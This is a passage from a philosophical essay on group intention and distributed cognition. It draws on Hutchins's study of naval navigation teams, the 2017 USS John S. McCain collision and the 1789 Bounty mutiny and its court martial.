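Suppose the ship is heading due north at 10 knots. A lighthouse stands ahead of her on the western shore, and a water tower stands 2,000 yards due east of it on the eastern shore. A beacon stands 1,000 yards south of the tower and 500 yards east of it. The port bearing taker reports 315 for the lighthouse. The starboard bearing taker reports 045 for the tower and 090 for the beacon. The ship is therefore south-east of the lighthouse and south-west of the tower, and the lines from these two landmarks cross 1,000 yards south of the midpoint between them. The beacon's line runs due west through the same point. Real bearings are never so exact, so the three lines normally form a small triangle.

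If the port bearing taker swaps two digits and reports 351, the line from the lighthouse runs almost due south and meets the tower's line more than 1,000 yards south-west of the ship. With only these two lines, the plotter would see a neat cross in the wrong place. But the beacon's line passes more than 700 yards north of the cross, so the small triangle becomes enormous. Seifert and Hutchins (1989), in *Learning from Error*, point out that two lines are enough to define a position, and that the third makes a mistake in any of them visible.

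The three-minute interval also makes the next step easy. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, says that the sailors divided the yards covered in three minutes by 100 to get the speed in knots. This rule of thumb works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is roughly 2,000 yards. A ship making 10 knots will therefore be about 1,000 yards further north at the next fix, directly between the lighthouse and the tower. The lines from these two landmarks would then lie on top of each other and could not show how far east or west the ship was, so the plotter needs to replace one of the landmarks.

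### What the bearing taker does intentionally

The port bearing taker lines up his sight with a lighthouse, reads 315 and says it into the telephone. This action can be described in several ways, and how many of them describe something he does intentionally depends on what he knows and on what the others are doing. He may understand the whole cycle, or he may have learned only his own station and think of the number as a reading, like one from a gas meter. Or there may be no cycle, as when the ship has become a museum and a visitor lines up the same sight with the same lighthouse and reads the scale to himself.

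| Description | He knows the cycle | He knows only his station | There is no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lining up the hairline with the lighthouse | Intentional | Intentional | Intentional |
| Reading 315 off the scale | Intentional | Intentional | Intentional |
| Reporting a number to the recorder | Intentional | Intentional | Not true |
| Giving the plotter a direction to draw | Intentional | True, but not intentional | Not true |
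| Helping to fix the ship's position | Intentional | True, but not intentional | Not true |

The man who knows only his station is helping to fix the ship's position, because the plotter uses his number, but he doesn't know that he is. He is like Anscombe's man who saws a plank without knowing that it is Smith's.

Real bearing takers did not fit either of the first two columns neatly. Seifert and Hutchins found that they knew what the numbers were for but had little reason to think about it, and often worked like meter readers. By Anscombe's test they still gave the plotter a direction intentionally, since they could have said so if asked. Their inattention showed in the mistakes they let through. A man who reads 351 for a lighthouse well off to his left will notice the mistake if he thinks of the number as a direction, because 351 is nearly dead ahead, but not if he thinks of it as three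 digits. Seifert and Hutchins suggested adding a picture of the full 360-degree circle to the instrument, which showed only part of the scale, to remind bearing takers that they were reporting directions.

One person can fix a ship's position, despite what the table might suggest, and at sea one person usually does. According to the chapter on *Piloting* in the American navigation manual known as Bowditch, a civilian navigator must often take and plot the bearings alone. On a large warship in a narrow channel, one person couldn't do all of this in three minutes. The need for a team is therefore causal in the sense defined earlier, and would disappear if the ship moved slowly enough. Reporting to the recorder, however, depends on the practice constitutively, because there must be a recorder and people who treat that sailor as the one who keeps the log.

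Even lining up the sight can involve other people. The French sociologist Bruno Latour, who also contributed to the *Review Symposium*, objected that Hutchins sometimes wrote as if the sailors compared the chart directly with the world, when navigational engineers and chartmakers had put landmarks on the shore near San Diego for sailors to sight. This is true of a lighthouse, but a bearing taker in a world without chartmakers could still point his sight at a headland.

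### Loss of steam off Ballast Point

The cycle came under strain one day as the *Palau* entered San Diego harbour. According to Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild*, the ship was moving at about 10 knots near Ballast Point, where the channel is narrow, when its propulsion plant failed. The steam left in the boiler's drum ran out within 40 seconds. The ship lost electrical power, and the helmsman reported that he had no helm, meaning that the wheel no longer turned the rudder. Sailors in a compartment near the stern had to turn the rudder with hand cranks.

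A ship of that size takes a long way to stop, and without steam she could not use her engines to slow down. The crew had to keep her in the channel while she lost speed and find somewhere to drop anchor. They anchored 25 minutes later, more than two miles further on. Hutchins gives much of the credit to the navigator's seamanship, but writes that nobody on the bridge acting alone could have brought the ship safely to anchor.

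It is fairly easy to say what the crew were doing intentionally up to this point. The captain and the navigator wanted the ship safely at anchor and gave orders to that end. The sailors at the cranks could not see the channel, but they knew they were steering the ship. If someone had asked each of them why he was doing his task, the answers would have fitted together. The next failure led to something that no such answer could explain.

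### A division of labour that nobody designed

The engineering failure also disabled the gyrocompass. The bearing takers could still measure the direction of a landmark relative to the ship's bow, but the plotter needed its direction from true north. To convert one to the other, the team had to add four numbers: the heading by the magnetic compass, the deviation, the variation and the relative bearing. For example, if the magnetic compass reads 005, the deviation is 1 degree east and the variation is 14 degrees east, a lighthouse 300 degrees clockwise from the bow has a true bearing of 5 + 1 + 14 + 300 = 320 degrees.

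Each bearing takes three additions, so a fix from three landmarks takes nine. Someone who first adds the heading, deviation and variation, then adds the total to each relative bearing, needs only five. A designer would look for shortcuts like this and would also consider who should do which sum, since the sailor who hears the relative bearings may not be the one who has the deviation card.

The team had no designer and very little time. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, describes a rather chaotic search through different ways of doing the sums and sharing them out. The team then settled into a stable arrangement that, in retrospect, looked like what one would hope a designer could produce. Some of it came from conscious reflection, but according to Hutchins the division of labour came mostly from individuals adapting to what each saw as the demands of his own task. One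 can imagine a recorder who, while waiting for the third bearing, adds the heading to the first two to save time. The plotter would then receive partly corrected numbers and do only what was left. After a few rounds, they would have a new system that neither had proposed.

Each man intended to get the next line onto the chart and to do the sums he did. But if someone had asked the recorder why the team was dividing the additions in that way, he might well have answered that he hadn't noticed it was. By Anscombe's test, then, the division of labour was not intentional, although every action that made it up was. In 1767 the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson described many social institutions in the same way, as the result of human action but not of human design. The *Palau*'s case is unusual because the division developed in minutes rather than centuries, and a researcher recorded it on tape.

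Hutchins goes further and says that the organisation itself discovered the solution before any of the participants did. "Discovered" seems too strong, because discovering a solution involves recognising it as one, and nothing in the evidence suggests that anybody or anything recognised this arrangement as a solution until the sailors did. It would be safer to say that the team reached it. The team's search counts as purposive behaviour, since its members kept changing what they did until the fixes came out properly again. But their goal was to get proper fixes, and the arrangement was only what they happened to be doing when they succeeded.

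Once the sailors had noticed the arrangement, they could keep to it on purpose, teach it to a newcomer and complain when someone did the wrong sum. What had been only a habit that worked would then have begun to be a practice, with a right and a wrong way of doing it, even if their movements and arithmetic stayed the same.

### The team as a cognitive system

More broadly, Hutchins claims that the navigation team and its instruments together form a cognitive system. Cognitive science had mostly described thinking as computation inside one head. Hutchins widened the idea of computation to cover any process in which representations change as they pass from one medium to another. The direction of the lighthouse appears first as the angle of a telescope, then as three digits, spoken words, a log entry, the setting of a protractor and finally a pencil line. Each step is trivial for the person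 who does it, but in the right order the steps compute the ship's position.

This way of talking let Hutchins compare the *Palau* with a Carolinian canoe. He used the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, how it represents the problem, and what physically carries out the work. The same description covers tools, which in Hutchins's view give a sailor a different and easier problem rather than amplifying his mental powers. With the hoey, for example, he lines up an edge with a mark instead of doing trigonometry.

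The best evidence that the team has properties of its own is how it handles its members' mistakes. Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error on the ships they observed, yet virtually none of the errors got past the team. The third line of bearing partly explains this, as does the way sailors are promoted. Novices start by taking bearings and move on to more complex work, following the same path that the information takes from the sight to the chart. The person who receives a bad number has therefore usually done the job that produced it and has a good idea of what went wrong, an advantage that nobody seems to have planned either.

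Sailors also correct work that isn't theirs. At noon one day, with the ship due west of the harbour, someone asked a novice how far west they could go and still be back by four o'clock. The novice measured how far the ship could travel in four hours and marked off that distance from the harbour entrance. A more experienced man who was watching pointed out that if the ship went that far, it would not be back by four. If the harbour was an hour away, the ship could go west for only an hour and a half, because the return would take two and a half hours. The watcher could see that the answer was wrong, and roughly how the novice had reached it, because the work was on the chart.

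However, Hutchins found in a computer simulation of groups of small neural networks that more communication between the networks sometimes made a group perform worse. The danger is that the members of a group will settle on one interpretation before they have looked at the evidence separately. A group can therefore be bad at weighing evidence even if each member is good at it, and examining the members one by one wouldn't reveal this.

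Hutchins meant the claim literally. When colleagues asked whether he was using a metaphor, he replied, "It's not a metaphorical extension at all" (quoted by Vaesen in *Giere's (in)appropriation of distributed cognition*). He argued that engineers had modelled the computer on groups of people working with symbols, and that psychologists had then modelled the mind on the computer, so the language of computation fitted groups like the bridge team before anyone applied it to the brain. Latour concluded that no sailor on the *Palau* could meaningfully say "I compute". That may be reasonable if it refers to computing the ship's position, but a sailor who adds 20 to 300 is certainly computing something.

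### Graham Button's objection

Graham Button, a sociologist at Xerox's European research centre, admired Hutchins's description of the crew but rejected the theory. In *Book Review*, Button (1997) wrote that the volume uneasily combined an excellent study of navigators at work with a call for cognitive science to take over the study of society. He argued that the account of the navigators would be just as convincing without any mention of cognition. Sociologists had been asking for decades how people with different roles manage to act together. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel, for instance, had answered that people design their actions so that others can see what they are doing. Button also thought that the computational model was wrong about individual minds, and saw no reason to expect it to do better with groups.

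Button is right about the work of any particular morning. For example, the bearing taker said 351, the lines made a huge triangle, and the plotter asked for the bearing again. That description seems complete, and saying that a cognitive system had detected an error would add nothing new.

The vocabulary is more useful for comparing one arrangement with another. Without a general way of describing how information moves, it is hard to say what a canoe and a warship have in common, or why a change in who talks to whom might make a crew worse at weighing evidence. Halverson, who had worked with this theory for years, defended it on similar practical grounds in *Activity Theory and Distributed Cognition* (2002). The theory shows, for example, how the same navigational task can pass from one person on watch in the open sea to a whole team in harbour. Halverson also denied that describing people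 and instruments in the same terms treats people as if they were instruments. This defence supports talk of information and representations, but it doesn't show that the team has a mind, which the word "cognitive" naturally suggests.

### Whether anyone but the plotter knows the position

The American philosopher of science Ronald Giere tried to keep the theory without that consequence. In *Scientific Cognition as Distributed Cognition*, he accepts that the team and its instruments form one cognitive system, and says that parts of the cognitive process take place in an instrument or on a chart. But he says that only the navigator, and perhaps an assistant, knows the ship's position until one of them tells the others in the pilothouse. In later work, Giere argued that only the human parts of such systems have knowledge, beliefs and agency. A person with a desktop computer can multiply ten-digit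 numbers they could not multiply alone, but it would be very odd to say that the person and the computer together had forgotten the answer, or regretted forgetting it.

Giere also considered where a cognitive system stops. A physics laboratory he had studied in Indiana ran on electricity from coal mined in the western United States, and he did not want to count the mines as part of the system. He therefore included only what makes a relevant difference to the result. This rule works well for the *Palau*. Her boilers kept the gyrocompass running, and the crew learned how much they depended on them when the steam failed. But the boilers had no influence on whether the lighthouse bore 315 or 320, so they were not part of the system that worked out her position. It is less clear how the rule applies to the chartmakers, who did influence the result. In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*,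 Hutchins later proposed shifting attention from single cases of people thinking with tools to the whole culture in which they think.

Vaesen replied that Giere cannot hold both that the navigation team's cognition is distributed and that only a person can know something. Each part of a system contributes to the system's job by doing something other than that job, as no single part of a watch keeps time. Suppose the navigation team's job is to produce knowledge of the ship's position. If only a person can turn a mark on the chart into knowledge, then the plotter does the whole job in the last step, and everything before it only supplies data. That is the traditional picture of one thinker using instruments, which Giere had set out to replace. In Vaesen's view, someone who fully accepts distributed cognition should say that the crew and instruments together know how to enter the port.

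This argument assumes that knowledge is what the team produces. If its product is a fix, a small triangle in the right place on the chart, then sighting, reporting, recording and plotting are each only part of producing it. Vaesen grants that a system can produce representations like this. Giere can then say that the team produced the fix and the plotter knew what it meant. In his reply, *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, Giere said that Vaesen had misread the principle that people and artefacts should count equally, and that he himself rejected it anyway. Consiglio and Martínez Manrique (2021) continued the dispute in *Cognición distribuida*, which re-examines Giere's refusal to attribute mental properties to whole systems.

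Blomberg thinks that cognitive science can study whole teams as thinkers only if they are agents in some sense. Some philosophers hold that a notebook or a telescope can become part of a person's mind when information flows very freely between the two. Blomberg points out that this doesn't help Hutchins, because the telephone line between the bearing takers and the plotter carries little more than three digits at a time. The philosopher Robert Rupert had objected that one can explain what a group does by what its members think and say to one another, without supposing that the group has a mind. Blomberg tentatively suggests that one could answer Rupert by finding a team that computes with representations that are not representations for any of its members.

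The fix cycle doesn't obviously contain any representation that the team understands but no individual member does. A three-digit bearing may mean less to the bearing taker than to the plotter, but somebody reads every number and every line at each stage. The division of labour that followed the loss of the gyrocompass was a pattern in what the sailors did, and neither the team nor anyone in it used that pattern to represent anything. It looks like a more promising candidate only because nobody on board had it in mind at first. Whether a crew can intend something together is a separate question, because sailors can share an aim without forming a single mind.

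## An order to the helmsman: the USS John S. McCain collision of 2017

Sailors who share an aim still have to settle who turns the wheel, and when. On a US warship they do this by giving and obeying orders. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes a ship leaving a pier. The conning officer, who directs the ship's movements, ordered "left standard rudder" to line it up with the first leg of its course. Standard rudder is a fixed angle, typically 15 degrees on a destroyer. The helmsman repeats such an order aloud so the officer can check that he has understood it. He then turns the wheel until the rudder is 15 degrees to the left and reports this, and the officer acknowledges the report. In this case the helmsman tried to carry out the order, but the ship did not respond.

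A sailor alone on a drifting ship could say "left standard rudder" to himself and then turn the wheel to the left, but he could not obey an order, because nobody would have given one. Nor could he relieve the watch, which a sailor does by telling the person on duty that he is taking over. And if there had never been any other sailors, he could not have the conn, the authority to direct a ship's movements, because authority is always over somebody.

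### What a practice adds to turning a wheel

In his 1955 paper on practices, John Rawls contrasted two ways of thinking about rules. In the first, a rule summarises past decisions. A captain who has found it wise to slow down in fog may make a rule of it, but he could slow down in fog before he had the rule, and he can set it aside if today's fog seems harmless. In the second, rules define a practice and create offices and moves that do not exist outside it. In Rawls's main example, baseball, people can throw a ball, run or swing a piece of wood without the game, but they cannot steal a base without it. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion has not understood the game. Similarly, a helmsman who believes he could direct the ship better than the conning officer can say so, but he does not gain the conn even if he is right.

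The offices in a practice also depend on one another. Okrent, in *Practices and Practicing*, discusses another of Rawls's examples, a trial. What a lawyer ought to do depends on the other roles in the trial, and the whole system of roles is itself a practice. A bridge watch has the same structure. The helmsman answers to the conning officer, who works under the officer of the deck, who is in charge of the ship's safety. Nobody could explain a helmsman's job without mentioning at least one of these officers.

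The American philosopher John Searle distinguished two kinds of rule in *Speech Acts* (1969). Regulative rules govern behaviour that could exist without them, as table manners govern eating. Constitutive rules make new forms of behaviour possible, as the rules of chess make checkmate possible, and they often have the form "X counts as Y in context C". Saying "I relieve you" counts as taking over the watch when a qualified sailor says it on the bridge to the person on duty, but not when he says it in a bar. Searle called the results of such rules institutional facts. One example is the fact that a certain lieutenant has the conn. Nobody could discover this by examining her body or where she is standing, because having the conn means that the watch accepts that she may give certain orders and that they must carry them out.

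The French philosopher Vincent Descombes argued in *The Institutions of Meaning* (1996) that some relations between people cannot be built up from separate individual acts. He drew on Charles Sanders Peirce's analysis of giving, in which the giver makes another person the owner of a thing. This requires some law or custom of ownership. It is not enough for one person to put a thing down and another to pick it up, since that also happens when someone loses a glove and a stranger finds it. Ordering and obeying are related in the same way. Suppose an officer reads "left standard rudder" aloud from a manual, and a helmsman who has not heard turns the wheel 15 degrees left to avoid a log. His movement matches the words, but he has not obeyed. To obey, he must act on the order as coming from someone with the right to give it, and an institution provides that right. He need not share the officer's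 aim, just as the pilot in Jonas's torpedo did not have to share his commander's.

Descombes's claim holds even for two castaways in a lifeboat, though the institution it requires can be very small. If one says "left" and the other pushes the tiller over, the first may only have given good advice that the second chose to take. It becomes an order only if both treat the first one's word as settling the matter even when the second disagrees, and by then they have made a rule about who commands.

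Practices also help people understand what someone is doing. In *The intelligibility of action*, MacIntyre (1986) holds that human actions are characteristically intelligible, whereas what machines do is neither intelligible nor unintelligible. He had given an example of an unintelligible action in *After Virtue* (1981). If he broke six eggs into a bowl during a lecture on Kant and added flour and sugar, he would be following a recipe correctly, but his audience would not understand what he was doing. A helmsman's turn to the left makes sense to the rest of the watch because it follows an order to turn left. If he made the same turn without an order, they would want an explanation.

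### Whether constitutive rules are a separate kind

Some philosophers doubt that Searle's distinction between regulative and constitutive rules can be drawn. Joseph Raz objected in 1975 that every rule both regulates behaviour and creates new descriptions of it. A rule that diners must wear ties, for instance, makes it possible to break the dress code. Frank Hindriks and Francesco Guala argued in 2015 that constitutive rules are regulative rules combined with a new term. On their view, the rules might require the helmsman to follow only one officer's steering orders once she has announced that she has the conn and the watch has acknowledged it. "Having the conn" is then only a convenient name for her position under these rules.

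Searle had partly anticipated Raz's point. He asked which descriptions of what someone did could still be given if the rule did not exist, leaving aside those that mention the rule itself. "He wore a tie" could be true without a dress code, but "he checkmated his opponent" could not be true without the rules of chess. Hindriks and Guala's rewriting does not remove this difference. If we replace "she has the conn" with a full list of who must do what on whose word, the list will still be about officers, helmsmen and their duties, and none of it could be true of a woman who had always lived alone on a raft. The objection makes rules harder to sort into two kinds, but the removal test only has to sort descriptions.

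Some cases remain hard to classify. US Navy procedure requires a captain who takes direct control of a ship's movements to announce it. If the announcement is what gives him control, a captain who makes no announcement has not taken it. If the rule only regulates how he takes control, he has taken it and broken a rule. This situation arose on the USS *John S. McCain* about a minute before it collided with a tanker.

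### From 05:19 to 05:24 in the Singapore Strait

The *McCain*, a destroyer with a crew of 280, entered the crowded Singapore Strait before dawn on 21 August 2017. The ship's officers had advised the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, to station a larger and more experienced team for the approach, but he put this off until six o'clock to let the crew rest.

A year earlier, the Navy had replaced the ship's traditional steering controls with a touch-screen system. In a 2019 ProPublica investigation, Miller, Rose and colleagues report that the system issued 63 alerts in August 2017, most of them about the steering, and that Sanchez had come to distrust it. At 04:36 he ordered the steering into backup manual mode, which he thought gave him more direct control. In normal mode, steering passes between stations only if the sailors at both press buttons to confirm. In backup mode, any station can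 take the steering without this confirmation. The designers allowed this so that sailors elsewhere in the ship could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the captain noticed at 05:19 that the helmsman was struggling to hold course while adjusting the throttles. The helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, had steered the ship alone only six times before. To make the steering easier, the captain ordered the watch to split the work, leaving the wheel with Bordeaux and giving the throttles to a second sailor at the neighbouring station, the lee helm. Nobody had discussed such a change at the previous day's briefing.

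At 05:20:39, while the watch was carrying out this order, control of the steering also moved to the lee helm. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the collision separately from the Navy. Its *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) attributes the transfer to a member of the watch who made it unintentionally. The three sailors at or near the consoles all denied touching anything that could have caused it. If the NTSB is right, one of them meant to transfer control of the throttles but transferred control of the steering. The others thought the watch was doing what the captain had ordered.

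The helmsman had been holding the rudder between one and four degrees to the right to keep the ship on her course of 230 degrees against a current. When the steering moved to the lee helm, the rudder returned to the centre and the ship began to turn left. He turned the wheel slightly left and then right, but the ship did not respond. He reported a loss of steering, meaning to warn the watch of a fault.

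The officers believed him, although the steering had not failed. They had the emergency announced, sent sailors to a steering compartment near the stern and switched on two red lights, the signal for a vessel that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require. The official Singaporean report, the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), found that nobody on the bridge had checked whether the steering had failed.

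The helmsman's report also interrupted the transfer of the throttles. The ship had two propeller shafts, each with its own throttle on the screen, and the watch normally kept the throttles "ganged" so that they moved together. The boatswain's mate of the watch, who supervised both helmsmen, had transferred only the port shaft to the lee helm when he had to stop to announce the emergency. The starboard shaft followed at about 05:22:04. The transfer uncoupled the throttles, and a sailor had to tick a box to gang them again. The lee helmsman remembered ticking it, but the Navy and the NTSB found that the shafts still worked separately.

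At almost the same moment, the captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* traces the order from the captain through the officer of the deck and the conning officer to the lee helmsman, who moved a throttle on his screen. He meant to slow the ship, and the officers thought he was doing so, but he slowed only the port shaft, to 44 revolutions a minute. The starboard shaft stayed at 87 for more than a minute. With more thrust on the right, the ship turned left faster. Between 05:22:04 and 05:23:24 she swung from 216 degrees to 183, and her rate of turn rose from about a quarter of a degree per second to more than half a degree.

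At 05:22:45 the executive officer, the second in command, pointed out that the ship was not slowing as quickly as he expected. The captain ordered 5 knots, and the conning officer repeated the order. The US Navy faults the captain for not announcing "that he had taken direct control of maneuvering orders". This wording treats the rule about announcements as regulative, because it implies that he had taken control without saying so. The lee helmsman could act on the order without knowing whether the captain or the conning officer had the conn, but if they had given different orders, he would have needed to know.

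At 05:23:00 the conning officer ordered right standard rudder, and a second later the sailors near the stern took control of the steering. The bridge took it back after 15 seconds, and the stern regained it after another 11. Miller and colleagues attribute this exchange to a misunderstanding about a large red button. Pressing the button brings the steering to the station where it is pressed, but many of the crew believed that the one on the bridge sent the steering aft. In their account, a sailor on the bridge pressed it to give the stern control and took control away instead. But according to Professional Mariner's summary of the NTSB's report, nobody on the bridge pressed it. The NTSB concluded that if someone had done so when the wheel first stopped working, the watch would have regained the steering and probably avoided the collision.

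During these transfers the rudder went 33 degrees to the left, the opposite of what the conning officer had ordered. Investigators give different accounts of what the sailor at the stern did, though the water pushed on the rudder in the same way whichever is right. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau says the crew there turned the rudder left to test the steering. If so, they moved the rudder intentionally, but not in order to turn the ship left. The US Navy says the helmsman there took control without first checking the rudder angle set on his console. In that case he meant to take over the steering but did not mean to turn left.

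The *McCain* had been overtaking the tanker *Alnic MC*, which was 582 yards away when the helmsman reported the loss of steering. The tanker's master saw the destroyer turn towards his path and thought she was deliberately crossing ahead of him to pass between his ship and the next one. He remarked sarcastically to his crew on her "good crossing action" in the middle of a channel. He tried to call her by radio and got no reply, but he assumed that a warship had the speed to get clear. No one on the *McCain* was trying to cross his bow. He had taken the destroyer's turn for a deliberate manoeuvre, which is usually a sensible assumption about a ship with officers on her bridge.

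At 05:23:58, the tanker's bow struck the destroyer's port side and tore open a sleeping compartment below the waterline, which flooded in under a minute. Ten of the twelve sailors inside died, and 48 others on the ship were injured.

### Errors of aim and errors of role

Some of these errors can be described by comparing what one man meant to do with what he did. The lee helmsman meant to slow the ship but slowed only one shaft. His mistake was in the performance, like that of Anscombe's shopper, whose basket does not match his list. Someone alone in a boat with two engines could make the same mistake, and might notice it when the boat swung round. Touching the wrong item on a menu is the same kind of error, and so is pressing a red button in the false belief that it transfers steering control elsewhere.

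Other errors were omissions. One of the NTSB's 27 conclusions, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, is that the bridge team was not monitoring how the lee helmsman carried out his orders and therefore did not notice the mismatched throttles. The cooks were not monitoring him either, but this was not an error, because it was not their job. Failing to look at his screen was a mistake only because of the roles on the bridge. The same is true of the failure to send nearby ships the radio warning that the captain's standing orders required.

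The helmsman's report that the ship had lost her steering was false, but he was right to speak up at once because his own wheel did nothing. The Navy criticised the senior officers and the rest of the watch for not questioning his report. If he had been alone on the ship, he could still have made the false judgment, but there would have been nobody else who could fail to question it.

Whether the captain's order to split the work was itself an error depends even more on the practice. The Navy called the arrangement an abnormal operating condition and blamed him for ordering it without clear notification. The Singaporean investigators considered it normal in heavy traffic and criticised only how the watch carried it out. According to Miller and colleagues, the Navy instructed destroyer captains after the collision to divide the two jobs whenever they used the system. This was in large part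 to let each sailor concentrate on one task, which had also been the captain's aim. The timing of his order is easier to criticise, because the NTSB found that changing the controls so close to other ships increased the risk.

The watch had few standards for the transfer itself. The NTSB concluded that the written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* adds that the Navy's manual did not mention the button for ganging the throttles. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate had come from a cruiser without the touch-screen system, and the chief petty officer responsible for training them had received at most an hour of instruction himself. The Navy's summary, given in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), found that nobody on the bridge watch, including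 the captain and the executive officer, had been properly trained to use the console in a steering emergency.

The crew therefore had a well-developed practice of giving, repeating and obeying orders, but hardly any shared practice for using the screens on which they carried the orders out. The lee helmsman defeated his own purpose when he left the throttles separate, but it is much less clear that he broke a rule anyone had taught him.

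The US Navy describes a commanding officer's responsibility for his ship as absolute, but it also says that no single person bears full responsibility for the collision. These statements are compatible if the first concerns the captain's office and the second concerns the causes of the collision. Prosecutors charged Sanchez, the captain, with homicide but dropped the charge, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, an offence that only someone with duties can commit. The NTSB named the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause of the collision.

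### What the crew took the steering system to be doing

As the destroyer swung left, an indicator in front of the captain showed the rudder at zero. The executive officer remembered wondering, "Why are we turning?" Both men concentrated on the steering, which had caused so many alarms, and overlooked the propellers. The executive officer used Anscombe's word, "why", but he was not asking for anyone's reason. A centred rudder, a current and one propeller turning faster than the other caused the turn, which no one intended. MacIntyre would call the system's part in the turn neither intelligible nor unintelligible.

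The system's design nevertheless had reasons behind it, and knowing them would have helped. A helmsman who knew that other stations could take the steering in backup mode, and why, might have suspected that one of them had taken it when his wheel stopped working. The consoles showed which station was in control, but only in a small box of green text. The crew thought the system had broken down, but it was responding to a different station. The NTSB concluded that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely. A Navy spokesman said the system had not played a major role, and blamed human error compounded by complacency and disregard for the requirements of standing watch.

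For more than two minutes, the helmsman had the job of steering, but his wheel was disconnected. The lee helmsman did not know that his station controlled the rudder. If someone had asked him why he was keeping the rudder in the centre, he would have said that he was not steering. By Anscombe's test, then, nobody was steering the ship intentionally, although each man was doing what he took to be his job.

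This separation could hardly have happened on a ship with a single wheel, because another sailor could have taken over the steering only by taking the wheel from the helmsman's hands. The NTSB recommended that destroyers with the touch-screen system use its computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. In those modes, neither sailor can take over the steering without the other knowing.

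## The mutiny on the Bounty and what a crew can be said to intend

Everyone on the bridge of the *John S. McCain* was trying to carry out the captain's orders. On the morning of 28 April 1789, part of the crew of HMS *Bounty*, a small British naval vessel, stopped doing so, and three years later a court had to decide which men those were. Most philosophical theories of group intention describe people who agree. The *Bounty* is a harder case because the 44 men on board split into two crews that day, and some of them did not clearly belong to either.

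### The seizure of the ship and the trial

The *Bounty* sailed from England at the end of 1787 to collect breadfruit plants in Tahiti and take them to the West Indies, where planters wanted them as food for slaves. Its commander, Lieutenant William Bligh, often humiliated his acting lieutenant, Fletcher Christian, in front of the crew. The ship left Tahiti in April 1789 after five months there. Three weeks later, shortly after five in the morning, Christian and a group of armed seamen seized Bligh in his nightshirt and tied his hands. They had got the key to the arms chest by telling the armourer, Joseph Coleman, that they wanted to shoot a shark, so although he handed it over intentionally, he did not intentionally arm a mutiny.

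By about ten o'clock the mutineers had put Bligh and 18 others into the ship's launch, a 23-foot open boat. The other 25 men stayed on the *Bounty*. Some of them wanted to go with Bligh, but the launch was overloaded, and the mutineers refused to let Coleman and two carpenter's mates leave. Bligh reached Timor in June. Christian tried to found a settlement on the island of Tubuai, failed, and took the ship back to Tahiti, where 16 men went ashore to stay. He then sailed away with the other eight and a party of Tahitians, and the Navy's search did not find them.

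In 1791 Captain Edward Edwards of HMS *Pandora* reached Tahiti and took prisoner the 14 *Bounty* men still alive there. Four of them drowned when the *Pandora* struck the Great Barrier Reef and sank. The other ten stood trial for mutiny and desertion at Portsmouth in September 1792. The transcript reproduced in Fateful Voyage's *Court Martials Resulting from Bounty Mutiny* lists ten prosecution witnesses, seven from the *Bounty* and three from the *Pandora*.

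On 18 September the court acquitted four of the ten and condemned six to death. The king pardoned two of the six, Peter Heywood and James Morrison, whom the court had recommended for mercy. A third, William Muspratt, won a reprieve on a legal technicality and later a pardon, as the Pitcairn Islands Study Center relates. The Navy hanged the other three, Thomas Burkitt, John Millward and Thomas Ellison, on board HMS *Brunswick* on 29 October. According to the ship's log, transcribed in Fateful Voyage's *HMS Brunswick Log Entries*, the signal gun was fired at 26 minutes past eleven.

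### What Peter Heywood was doing by staying aboard

Heywood was a midshipman, or trainee officer, aged 16 at the time of the mutiny. Bligh named him as one of the ringleaders. Everyone at the trial accepted that he had stayed on the *Bounty* when the launch left, but they disagreed about what else he was doing by staying, since a man who stays on a captured ship may be joining the mutiny, saving his own life or failing to get away.

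The witnesses gave the court very little evidence of what Heywood intended. William Purcell, the carpenter, had seen him with his hand on a cutlass, which he dropped when Purcell asked what he was doing with it. Purcell put this down to youth and excitement, and did not think Heywood had taken part. John Hallett, another midshipman, testified that Bligh had said something to Heywood while a mutineer held a bayonet to Bligh's breast, and that Heywood "laughed, turned round and walked away". Bligh never mentioned the laugh in his own account. A third midshipman, Thomas Hayward, had asked Heywood what he meant to do. Heywood said he would remain with the ship, and Hayward assumed that he had sided with the mutineers, though a boy afraid of drowning in an overloaded boat could have given the same answer.

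In the defence he presented on 17 September, Heywood gave two different answers to Anscombe's question "Why?". The first was that he had not really chosen to stay. He had seen the ship and the launch without realising that he was free to choose between them, or that anyone would later call his choice a crime. He had also watched Christian order his messmates Hallett and Hayward into the launch. One was badly shaken and the other wept, which made it seem that anyone who went in the launch would die.

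Heywood's second answer was that he had tried to leave. When someone suggested that people would think him guilty if he stayed, he told the boatswain, William Cole, that he would fetch a few things and follow him into the boat. He went below, and the mutineers kept him there. Cole testified that they had detained Heywood against his will.

These answers are consistent only if they apply to different parts of the morning. On Heywood's account, he stayed at first without having decided to, and later because he could not get out. "Staying aboard" describes what he did throughout, but he never stayed in order to help take the ship. If he was telling the truth, he did not intentionally join the mutiny, although anyone counting from the launch would have included him among the mutineers.

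The verdict does not show whether the court believed Heywood, because the Articles of War, the Navy's penal code, also made it an offence to be present at a mutiny and not do one's utmost to suppress it. Heywood could break that rule by doing nothing, just as the *McCain*'s bridge team erred by not watching the lee helmsman's screen. The court cited only "various circumstances" when it recommended him to mercy. According to the *Heywood Manuscript Letters*, a Captain Montagu read him an unconditional pardon on 27 October, two days before the hangings. Heywood had powerful relatives and legal counsel, and the three men who were hanged had neither. He returned to the Navy and became a captain.

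### Plans that interlock

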